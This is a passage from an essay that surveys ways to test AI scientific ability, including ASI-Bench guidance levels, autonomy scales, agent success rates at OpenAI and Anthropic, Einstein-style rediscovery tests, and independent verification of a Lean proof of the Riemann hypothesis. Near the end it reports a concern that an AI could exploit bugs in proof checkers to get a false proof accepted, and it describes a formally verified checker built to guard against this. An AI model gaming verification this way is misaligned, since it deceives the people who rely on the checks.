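The average score fell by 24.29 points between B1 and B3. Removing the detailed procedure but keeping the general method, from B1 to B2, accounts for 21.82 of those points, or about nine tenths of the loss. Removing the method too, from B2 to B3, accounts for only 2.48.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a working procedure, rather than choosing the method. This may surprise readers who see the choice as creative and the rest as routine, but it fits the dry experiments in SGI-Bench, where models often wrote code that ran smoothly but gave wrong answers.

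The conclusion is less secure than it looks from the numbers, because B1 in the ripple project contains the equation as well as a procedure, and B2 leaves the equation out. Finding the equation that governs a system is a large part of physics, so some of the 21.82 points may reflect a failure to find the right model of the world. Contributors of new projects are told to include equations in B1, so other projects probably have the same problem. Testers could separate the difficulty of finding the equation from the difficulty of solving it with a version that gives the equation but no steps for solving it.

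The small loss between B2 and B3 also doesn't prove that the systems are good at choosing methods, because a system that can't carry out the right method loses nothing by choosing a wrong one. The six configurations with the lowest B2 scores lost an average of only 0.7 points when they had to choose for themselves, while the other twelve lost an average of 3.4. Kimi K3 lost 7.5 points in Claude Code. This suggests that choosing a method could matter more as systems get better at carrying methods out. However, the strongest configuration scored two points higher on B3 than on B2, a difference small enough to be chance.

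Systems also used the most tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) when they had partial guidance. The average system used 6.91 million on a B2 project, compared with 4.35 million on B1 and about 5.4 million on B3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming a method can commit a system to one approach but still leave it to reconstruct all the details. B2 is therefore not simply an easier version of B3, and the average scores may hide cases in which the advice hindered the system.

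The distractions in B4 made almost no difference to the average score. But in the ripple project, the distracting text mentions pseudospectral solvers and exponential integrators, the two main parts of the B1 method. A system could have picked up a useful hint from it, so the result is weak evidence that the systems can ignore irrelevant information.

B3 tests whether a system can recognise which known method a problem needs and make it work. Zhou and colleagues describe the independent choice of a method as a test of innovation, which seems too generous. ETDRK4 is a published technique, so a model may have learned it in training and could still recall it when the instructions leave it out. Choosing and applying a known method is still a real scientific skill, and most scientists use it far more often than they invent a method.

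### Levels of autonomy

*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of how much a system does by itself. A "computational oracle" makes predictions, while people define the task and interpret the output. An "automated research assistant" carries out parts of an investigation, but people supply the goal and the initial hypothesis. An "autonomous scientific partner" carries out the whole research cycle, while people set the broad direction and check its discoveries. A "generative architect", which does not exist yet, would invent new instruments, methods or theoretical frameworks.

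The most important boundary is between the assistant and the partner. In the mathematical version of the scale, an assistant receives a goal and chooses a sequence of actions to reach it. A partner chooses its actions to gain as much information as possible about a set of hypotheses, which it can change as it goes. A system with a perfect B3 score would fall somewhere between these levels, because it would have found its own model of the data, but only to reach a goal that someone else had set.

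The scale describes roles but gives no test for them, so it is easy to place systems too high. Wei and colleagues count Coscientist as a partner because it researched, designed and carried out a chemical reaction by itself. That was impressive automation, but their definition of a partner also requires new and non-obvious hypotheses, and a system can carry out a reaction without proposing any.

A single level of autonomy can also hide large differences between stages of research. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that links levels of autonomy to these stages, so a system could rank high at running experiments and low at framing problems. They expect some division of work between AI and people to last, with AI doing large-scale exploration and execution while people remain central to framing problems and judging results.

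### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

ASI-Bench uses projects that experts prepared for a test. OpenAI has instead measured how often its agents succeed at the work its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the basic approach. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain.

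OpenAI published a second report in November, using an updated method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

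These are real tasks, which is a clear advantage over a benchmark, but they change from month to month. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase can't be attributed to better agents alone.

An agent's success rate depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If the researchers noticed the difference and made three quarters of the tasks monitoring, the rate would rise to 65.5% without any improvement in the agents. ASI-Bench avoids this problem by giving every system the same projects.

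"Unaided" here means that nobody intervened once the work had begun, but a researcher had already decided that the task was worth doing and described it. OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Such a system falls far short of SGI, and the figures cover only AI research.

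Anthropic has published a percentage that looks similar to OpenAI's but measures something else. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. A task could meet Anthropic's standard and fail OpenAI's because a person stepped in once. Anthropic also weights tasks by working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude produces.

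### Who chooses the question

The definition of SGI includes the ability to conceive an investigation, but neither of these measures tests it. In ASI-Bench, people choose the problem, collect the data and decide what counts as success. At OpenAI, researchers choose what to delegate.

This is a serious gap because much of a scientist's skill lies in choosing questions. B3 would give the same score to two biologists who are equally good at analysing a dataset, even if one had a much better sense of which dataset is worth collecting.

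Experience inside AI companies suggests that the gap matters in practice. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

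According to a summary by Globaia, the outside evaluator METR found a similar division of labour when it reviewed Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR concluded that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers, and that it could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

Zhou and colleagues can score B3 exactly as they score B1 only because the goal stays the same. They require every project to have a reproducible target result, which the experts produce in advance with a reference program. A fifth version of ASI-Bench could give the system an archive of data and no goal, and require it to find something worth investigating. But if each system chose its own goal, there would be no common target. Testers who withdraw more guidance therefore get closer to real research but lose the controlled comparison that makes ASI-Bench informative.

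The projects are also short. An agent finishes one in less than an hour on average, so the scores don't show whether it could keep an investigation going for weeks or recognise that a line of work has failed and abandon it.

### Whether asking for help should count against a system

Human scientists rarely work without help. A biologist may ask a statistician how to analyse her data, and a doctoral student may ask a supervisor which experiment to try next. Few people would think them better scientists if they refused to ask. A strict ban on guidance would hold AI to a standard that most human scientists don't meet.

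But there is a difference between consulting someone and following instructions. The biologist has noticed that she needs advice, has decided whom to ask, and can reject the answer. In B1, the system gets the whole method whether it needs it or not. A fairer test might let the system ask questions and keep a record of them. The record is important, because a system that asked what to do at every step would be following a recipe after all. (Documented autonomy also matters when people decide whether to credit an AI with a discovery.)

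*PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test along these lines, with 200 tasks from five benchmarks, including 40 from ASI-Bench. In those 40, the agent receives only the objective, and a simulated researcher holds the guidance about methods. The agent proposes an approach, waits for approval, does the work and reports back. The researcher then accepts the result or asks for a revision. A language model plays the researcher, with one of four personal profiles or with none. One profile describes an engineer who likes detailed, concrete explanations, and another a business specialist who is brief and direct.

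The results suggest that finding out what one needs to know is partly separate from doing the work well. In some tasks, the agent had to recover facts that the researcher had not volunteered. Gemini 3 Flash recovered 90% of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 75%, yet Gemini 3.7 Flash had a much higher average score across all tasks (48.17 against 31.98). A test that forbids questions would not measure the older model's strength in recovering these facts.

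One conversation gives an example of useful consultation. The researcher had approved an analysis of gene activity, but the agent found that the required software was not installed. It stopped, explained the problem and asked for permission to use a different statistical method. The researcher agreed, on condition that the agent labelled the new tests correctly. In a matching conversation without a personal profile, the agent used another analysis, did not run into the problem and reached the same answer. A reader could not tell from the final scores that only the first agent had faced an obstacle and handled it responsibly.

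This benchmark is a limited test of autonomy. The same model plays both agent and researcher, so a weak agent also gets a weak adviser. Because all five settings include a simulated researcher, comparing them can't show how much having one helps. The overall scores combine five benchmarks, so they aren't comparable to the B3 scores from ASI-Bench.

A more direct experiment would run each ASI-Bench project in three ways: with nobody to ask, with an adviser who only answers questions, and with the full B1 instructions. If a system with an adviser came close to its B1 score after asking two or three good questions, its poor B3 score would be mostly due to the rule against asking. It would then be hard to deny that the system could do science the way people do. If the system needed an answer at every step, or never worked out what to ask, supporters of the autonomy view would be right to doubt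 it.

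## The view that it means rediscovering a past breakthrough

Systems that choose their own questions are hard to compare because they have no common target. Supporters of the rediscovery view use a past breakthrough as the target, and the system has to reach it using only what scientists knew beforehand. Testers already know the answer, so they can check the system's result immediately.

A famous breakthrough also takes more than skill with known methods. Albert Einstein's general relativity, from 1915, explains gravity as a curving of space and time. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that nobody could have found this theory by fitting formulas to data. Newton's theory matched the measurements with one known exception, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program searching for the formula with the smallest error would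 probably have kept Newton's.

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, concludes that current language models could not have invented general relativity, because Einstein got there by imagining what a falling person would feel and language models have no such experience to draw on. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice contradictions between theories, and one of Einstein's motives was that Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, conflicted with the newer physics of electromagnetic fields. An AI might start from that conflict without imagining a fall.

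### From good students to Einstein

*The Einstein AI model*, a 2025 essay by Thomas Wolf, gives a personal argument for tests of this kind. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, got top marks at school and could predict the exam questions, but he was a mediocre researcher as a doctoral student. He struggled to invent anything that wasn't already in a book, or to doubt what he had learned. He thinks that AI benchmarks reward the same talent his exams did. Copernicus contradicted all the knowledge of his day when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, and questions with settled answers can't detect the ability to do that. Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it could not yet know about.

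Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A system would be trained only on what people knew up to 1911, to see whether it could derive general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that could do this would be AGI.

That seems too strong. In the same speech, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A system that derived general relativity would show astonishing ability in theoretical physics, but it might still be unable to plan a drug trial.

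### Yin's seven tests

The earliest of these proposals, Xiaoxin Yin's *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024), also describes its tasks in the most detail. Yin chose seven discoveries that a system could make from data or a simulation alone.

| Test | What the system gets | What it must find |
|---|---|---|
| Heliocentric model | Positions of objects in the night sky at any moment | Kepler's three laws, and that the planets orbit the Sun |
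| Laws of motion | Control of objects in the video game Minecraft | The law of inertia, and acceleration under gravity |
| Vibrating strings | Positions of every point on simulated strings | The equation for the string's motion |
| Maxwell's equations | A simulator of electric and magnetic fields | The equations, or equivalent ones |
| Initial value problems | Mathematical software | A way to calculate change that is as accurate as the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method |
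| Huffman coding | A large body of text, and functions for handling bits | A code that gives common characters shorter sequences |
| Sorting | Many examples of sorted lists, and Python | A fast sorting algorithm |

The system may not learn from any human writing that could contain clues. In the string test, it may not even know calculus. The equation it has to find is

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

where u is how far a point on the string is from its resting position. The left side is the point's acceleration, and the right side measures how sharply the string bends there, so the most sharply bent parts accelerate fastest. A system that already knew calculus could find this by trying out combinations of second derivatives. Yin wants it to come up with the idea of a derivative first.

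Some of the tests accept a different solution from the historical one. For example, any method at least as accurate as the Runge-Kutta method for calculating how a quantity changes over time passes, even if it looks nothing like Runge-Kutta. If a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own size, its exact value after one unit of time is about 2.718. In a single step, Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate this, gives 2, while Runge-Kutta gives 2.708.

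Yin gives two reasons for starting with old discoveries. People would disagree about how important a new discovery was and how much humans had contributed to it. A system would also have to outdo the best living experts to make a new discovery. Yin compares this to beating the world champion at Go, and rediscovery to beating a top player from a thousand years ago.

Keeping out human knowledge limits the choice of subjects. Yin leaves out chemistry, biology and geology, because they need physical experiments or have too few observations, and any wider reading might reveal the answer. Simulations can also differ from nature. Yin's sample code for the motion test puts a stone block in mid-air and checks on it a second later. In Minecraft, stone blocks stay where players put them, even with nothing underneath. A system that reported this would fail the test even though it had described its world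 correctly.

### The Einstein Test

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, set out a general procedure that could use many different breakthroughs. The computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone have since joined them, and the test now works like this:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure, and the testers check that nothing in them would steer it towards a particular answer.
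2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough, which the developers don't know in advance.
3. The committee collects all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The system trains on this collection and can return to it during the test.
4. The testers give the system the problems that scientists of the time were trying to solve.
5. The system can ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the results if the experiment was possible at the time. If it wasn't, the system can design equipment that would make it possible.
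6. The test ends when the system states that it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up.
7. The experts compare its answer with the historical one. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent or goes further.

Under the original proposal, testers should not even imply that an answer exists, so that the system is free to decide there is none. They can also refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the ones behind the real discovery.

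The third step rules out every well-known AI model, including those scientists already use, because they were all trained on text about relativity. Developers have to train a new model from scratch for each cut-off date, so the test evaluates a way of building models.

The sixth step is so harsh that Einstein would have failed it. Zahavy recounts that in 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but rejected them in the mistaken belief that they contradicted Newton's law where gravity is weak. They published an incorrect theory instead, and Einstein needed two more years to correct it. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that some challenges could also measure how close an answer is, for example by how well it predicts an orbit. Allowing a system to withdraw a wrong answer would also help.

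### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have already trained language models on historical text, which is the first thing Hassabis's proposal needs. Michael Hla built GPT-1900 from about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model whose reading stops at the end of 1930. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM and compared all three on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.)

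| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens of text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |

Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than that on the harder ones. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4% on the easier questions and 51.6% on the harder ones. The questions' modern wording and the modern knowledge they require may explain some of the gap, but a model that struggles with school science is very unlikely to work through the mathematics of general relativity.

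Levine and colleagues cite Hassabis's question as an inspiration, but their test is more modest. They showed their models a few programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after the cut-off, and asked for new ones. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Larger models did better at the task.

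### Later knowledge in old books

These models are supposed to contain no information from after their cut-off dates, but some do. An earlier version of Talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get into the training data through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or through wrong dates in library catalogues.

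Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. Libraries may date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from 1964 can count as a text from before 1913. This error is especially serious for a test of scientific discovery because many scientific journals run for a century or more, so it could let in papers that the test has to exclude.

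One way to look for leaks is to measure how unlikely a text is according to a model, in bits per byte. A 100-byte sentence that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ scores one bit per byte, and a less likely sentence of the same length scores higher. Descriptions of events after the cut-off should score higher than descriptions of earlier events, and for these models they do. But an average can hide a few leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models about each event directly. Talkie gave some correct information on about nine (0.9%) of the 1,025 events after its cut-off.

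That is a low rate, but one leaked textbook on relativity could invalidate the test. By the same standard, Talkie recalled only about half of the events from before its cut-off, so its training data may also include later events that it failed to recall.

A model may also know less about the years just before its cut-off than the date suggests. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, found that the model's surprise rose gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up much of its material stop in 1820. A model with a 1911 cut-off might likewise know the 1880s well but know the years after 1905, which it would need most, poorly.

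Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions by training on answers written by modern language models, and Talkie learned from Claude models' feedback. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by building TypewriterLM's example answers from words in the historical documents.

### What the question and the date give away

Even with a clean collection of texts, the question can give away part of the answer. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians of science to work out what the discoverers were asking before they knew the answer. One of their own examples shows how hard this is. To test whether a system can rediscover special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, they suggest asking it to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Zahavy notes that before Einstein, physicists such as Henri Poincaré treated the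 altered time in their equations as fictitious. Einstein's radical step was to treat it as real time, and asking the system why moving clocks run slow gives that step away.

The cut-off date can also give the system a hint. Einstein realised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity, an idea that became a foundation of general relativity, so text from before 1911 could include it. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but couldn't come up with them. If he is right, Hassabis's 1911 cut-off gives the system part of the hardest step. The system would still have a lot to do, because Einstein didn't turn to the mathematics of curved space until 1912, but a 1906 cut-off would better test whether it could come up with the assumptions itself.

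An earlier date makes the right answer look less plausible as well as harder to find. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes judging theories by how well they fit the established principles of physics. General relativity would have looked very implausible under the principles of 1900, but it fitted well with those of 1915, which included special relativity.

Even a neutral question gives the AI part of the discovery, since Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity needed a new theory. Wolf makes a comparison with Go, saying that mastering the game is impressive but inventing it is the bigger challenge, and that the equivalent in science is asking a truly original question (Fortune, 2025). Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that AI for physics cannot pose the right questions.

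A historical test could let the system choose the question. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes having a system suggest questions from the literature up to some date, then comparing them with what scientists went on to do. This avoids relying on anyone's opinion of the questions, but it rewards a system for predicting which questions became popular, so an excellent question that everyone overlooked would earn no credit. A modern model may also have learned in training which questions scientists took up.

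### Too little to read

Old text is scarce, and much of it is hard for computers to read. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription tools make fewer mistakes but sometimes contaminate the text with modern facts.

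Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931. They expect this to be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far weaker than the models of 2026. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text. Very little of the text is scientific. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's collection, though its books include works on science. The collection is entirely in English, but Einstein published his main papers on relativity in German.

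For these reasons, a small historical model's failure to discover relativity is weak evidence about AI in general. It shows that this model, trained on this text, could not do it, but we would expect the same result whether or not a larger model could succeed. A useful control would be a second model of the same size, also trained on explanations of relativity. If that model still couldn't explain the theory, the first model's failure would be due to general weakness rather than a lack of originality.

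Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail their test and still make great discoveries with today's data. But they reply that people become experts after reading far less than a language model does, which suggests that the brain's design matters more than the amount of text. They therefore expect at least some superintelligent systems to pass with old data alone. That may be so, but the test then partly measures how well a system learns from little data, and a system could fail it even if it would become a good physicist after reading a trillion words.

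### Disguised and recent problems

Testers can avoid the shortage of text by using a modern model and hiding the answer from it. An early abstract for *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, describes restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without the vocabulary of their field. However, a model may still recognise the discovery. Anyone who has read about Einstein will recognise a puzzle about a person in a closed box who can't tell falling from floating, even if it never mentions gravity.

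The full study, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues' *AInstein* (2025), uses recent problems instead, much as Wolf suggested. A language model turned the abstracts of 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, into descriptions of the problem without the solution. Other models then proposed solutions and revised them in response to criticism, with no access to the internet. (Some benchmarks go further and ask agents to recover a recent paper's findings by doing the research.)

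An LLM judge considered more than 70% of the solutions from the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, feasible and complete, but at most 19% matched the published approach. In one success, two models independently found a paper's central idea, which was to extend a type of artificial memory to a curved geometry that suits hierarchical data. In one failure, the paper had sped up AI agents by borrowing a technique from computer processors, which start on work before it is certain to be needed. The models suggested more ordinary improvements, such as storing earlier results. Mishra and colleagues found that models generally did well with familiar methods and badly when the solution came from another field.

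They take the many successes and few matches as evidence that the models were solving problems rather than remembering answers. This is only partly convincing, because a model can also remember a different answer. In another of their examples, both models proposed well-established statistical methods that they could have known from training. Nobody built or tested the solutions, but twenty experts compared some of them with published ones, on newer problems that the models could not have seen. Leaving out ties, the experts thought the model's solution solved the problem better 73.5% of the time, though they often disagreed with one another.

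These results also show that rediscovery is a less suitable measure in engineering, where a problem can have many good solutions. A system that finds a better solution than the original paper's would count as failing. Matching the historical answer makes more sense in physics, where experts can check whether two theories are mathematically equivalent.

ARIA avoids known answers by using virtual worlds whose laws are completely different from those of our universe, so a model can't have read them anywhere. This removes most of the contamination problem and lets testers use the strongest models. But people had to invent those laws and keep them simple, and discovering them may not require the kind of conceptual change that Einstein made.

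### One theory for all of science

Most science is unlike the discovery of general relativity. A biologist who finds out what a gene does needs careful experiments more than a new theory. Most good scientists never make a famous discovery, so expecting an AI to match Einstein would demand far more than the definition of SGI requires, and it would test only physics.

Benrimoh and colleagues would use more than one breakthrough, and write that one success would be remarkable, while five or ten would be extraordinary. The secrecy in the second step also discourages developers from building a system that is good only at relativity. But the range of breakthroughs is still narrow. Benrimoh and colleagues concentrate on physics and mathematics because solutions there are easier to verify. They also exclude discoveries that came mainly from luck or exhaustive search, such as penicillin and, in their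 view, the periodic table.

They also plan a second version of the test. Systems that had rediscovered past breakthroughs would train on everything people know today and try to make new ones. They would start with problems in mathematics and physics, then move on to areas such as medicine and politics, where a problem may have several good solutions. With no historical answer to compare against, the experts would have to find out for themselves whether each discovery was true.

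## The view that only new discoveries count

The planned second version of the Einstein Test would require a system to make discoveries that nobody has made yet. Supporters of the new-discovery view think this is the only test that counts, provided outsiders confirm the discoveries.

Their argument starts from the fact that experiments can test a scientific claim without a benchmark. People wrote the answer key for SGI-Bench, the reference programs for ASI-Bench and the laws of ARIA's virtual worlds. These people may have made mistakes, and a model can learn what such people tend to reward. Whether a drug slows the growth of a tumour doesn't depend on how elegant the hypothesis behind it is. King thinks science suits AI partly because an experimenter, unlike a general or a businesswoman, has no opponent trying to mislead her.

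A model also can't remember an answer that nobody knew, so contamination is much less of a worry. And there is no upper limit on the ability that new discoveries can demonstrate. A test with known answers can show that a system is as good as the people who wrote the test, but not that it is better.

King accepts that rediscovering a known law is some evidence of a system's competence, but he considers a "prospective" test on an unsolved problem much stronger. In such a test, the testers record the question, the information available, the system's configuration and what people have contributed before anyone knows the result. An independent experiment, observation or proof then settles whether the claim is true. Recording these details first matters because a team that has just succeeded can easily forget the hints it gave and the runs that failed.

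### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The best-known version of this view is the Nobel Turing Challenge, proposed by the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano. Its goal is to develop, by 2050, AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries on their own. King, who believes progress is ahead of schedule, would accept work of comparable importance without an actual prize. That is sensible, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and the committees often wait decades to honour a discovery.

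Wei and colleagues suggest a "Nobel-Turing Test" as a benchmark for their highest level of autonomy, the "generative architect" that invents new methods or frameworks. The test doesn't fit that level very well. The 2020 Nobel Prize in medicine went to three scientists for discovering the hepatitis C virus. Their work didn't require a new framework for biology, so a system one level lower could in principle make a similar discovery.

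King warns against declaring the challenge won after one striking demonstration. He sets out seven requirements, and each would take some work to establish.

| Requirement | What it would take in practice |
|---|---|
| A new and important result | A search of papers, preprints, patents, databases and everything the model could read, and outside experts to judge importance |
| A decisive idea from the machine | A record of who or what first proposed each idea |
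| High autonomy, clearly documented | A log of every human intervention |
| Compelling evidence | A well-controlled experiment or observation, or a complete proof |
| Independent verification | Another laboratory with different equipment, or proof checkers that other people wrote |
| Faithful communication | A report that states the result and its limitations |
| Repeatability | Success on more than one problem |

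Novelty is hard to judge because a new idea may consist entirely of old parts. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers linked fish oil to blood thickness, and another linked blood thickness to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper linked fish oil to the syndrome, so he proposed the link himself. King counts such combinations as potentially creative, and judges a contribution by whether it changed what people could predict, explain or do. An AI would deserve credit for making Swanson's connection first, but not if it had read about the connection in an obscure patent.

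King documents autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. A level 3 system chooses and runs its own experiments, but people have set the question and the range of possible experiments. At level 4, it forms its own smaller questions within a broad field that people have chosen. At level 5, it identifies important problems without help. King would assign the level based on what people actually did, weighing their interventions by importance rather than simply counting them, because a technician can replace forty bottles of reagent without affecting the science, while one remark from an expert can reveal the answer.

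Repeating an experiment also isn't enough to confirm a result independently. If a laboratory's thermometer reads two degrees too high, the robot can run the same experiment a hundred times and get matching results that are all wrong. A second laboratory with its own thermometer has a good chance of exposing the mistake.

### Four cases

Four well-known cases show how differently "an AI made a discovery" can turn out under these requirements.

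| Case | Who chose the problem | What the machine did | How people checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (2009) | Its builders | Formed hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose, ran and interpreted experiments | The builders confirmed its conclusions by hand |
| The AI Scientist's workshop paper (2025) | People chose the workshop and its theme | Had the idea, wrote and ran the code, and wrote the paper | Human reviewers read the paper |
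| Robin (2025) | People named a disease | Proposed experiments and drugs, and analysed the data | People tested the drugs on cells |
| The Riemann hypothesis (2026) | A mathematician took up a problem from 1859 | Worked out much of the proof and helped to write it as code | Many people ran independent proof checkers |

Adam still has one of the best records on autonomy, because it searched for the genes behind certain yeast enzymes and ran the experiments itself. But people had fixed its question and its possible experiments, which corresponds to level 3. King lists its narrow and highly structured domain as its main limitation. Finding which gene makes which enzyme is useful, ordinary biology. Adam's builders also did the manual checks, which therefore provide weaker support than confirmation by another laboratory.

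The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, automates research on machine learning. Tie and colleagues call its first version the first fully autonomous loop for generating papers. The second version explores several research directions in parallel. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers by the second version to a workshop at the ICLR conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, which reported that a method for training neural networks had not brought the expected benefit, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. The company withdrew it before publication, as planned.

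The developers' own account of the project appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The reviewers for *Nature* were judging that account, while the workshop reviewers were judging a paper that the AI Scientist wrote.

Passing human peer review is an achievement and better evidence than approval from an AI judge, but it is still a modest outside check. Reviewers usually judge whether a paper is plausible, clear and interesting, and they rarely repeat the experiments. Workshops also accept a larger share of papers than the main conference. The company's staff chose which three papers to submit, so the one acceptance doesn't show how good the system's average paper was. King judges that the insights remain "largely incremental", because the system varies existing machine learning programs and stays close to the code it starts with.

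Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, went further because its ideas were tested in laboratory experiments. People gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Robin read the literature, proposed a way to test drugs on retinal cells, suggested candidates and analysed the results. One candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. People did all the laboratory work, and King lists the lack of an automated physical loop as the main limitation of such systems. The experiments support Robin's prediction of how ripasudil affects the cells, but only a clinical trial could show that the drug saves patients' sight.

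### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a news report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes on 20 November. The announcement got little attention because Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, on the same day.

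The hypothesis dates from 1859. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that it concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes never strays far from its expected value. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral li(x), estimates the number of primes up to x. For one million it gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies this limit on the error for every x of at least 2,657:

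error < (√x × ln x) ÷ 8π

For one million, the limit is about 550. Before the proof, computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but only a proof could rule out an exception further along, and a single one would have refuted the hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude wrote their 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's version. Several proof checkers, some from third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

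Comparing the statements was essential because a correct proof can prove the wrong theorem. If someone had accidentally defined the zeta function so that it had no zeros the proof needed to address, Lean would have accepted a short proof of a worthless theorem.

Using several checkers also protects against bugs in the checkers themselves. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models had become very good at finding software bugs, including several in Lean's own checker and in others. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had seen no AI do this without being asked, but he wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. It accepted Alpöge's proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, separately compiled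 all 175,187 modules of the code. He used Claude Code to run his checks, but the programs that accepted the proof were not language models, and many other people reproduced the compilation.

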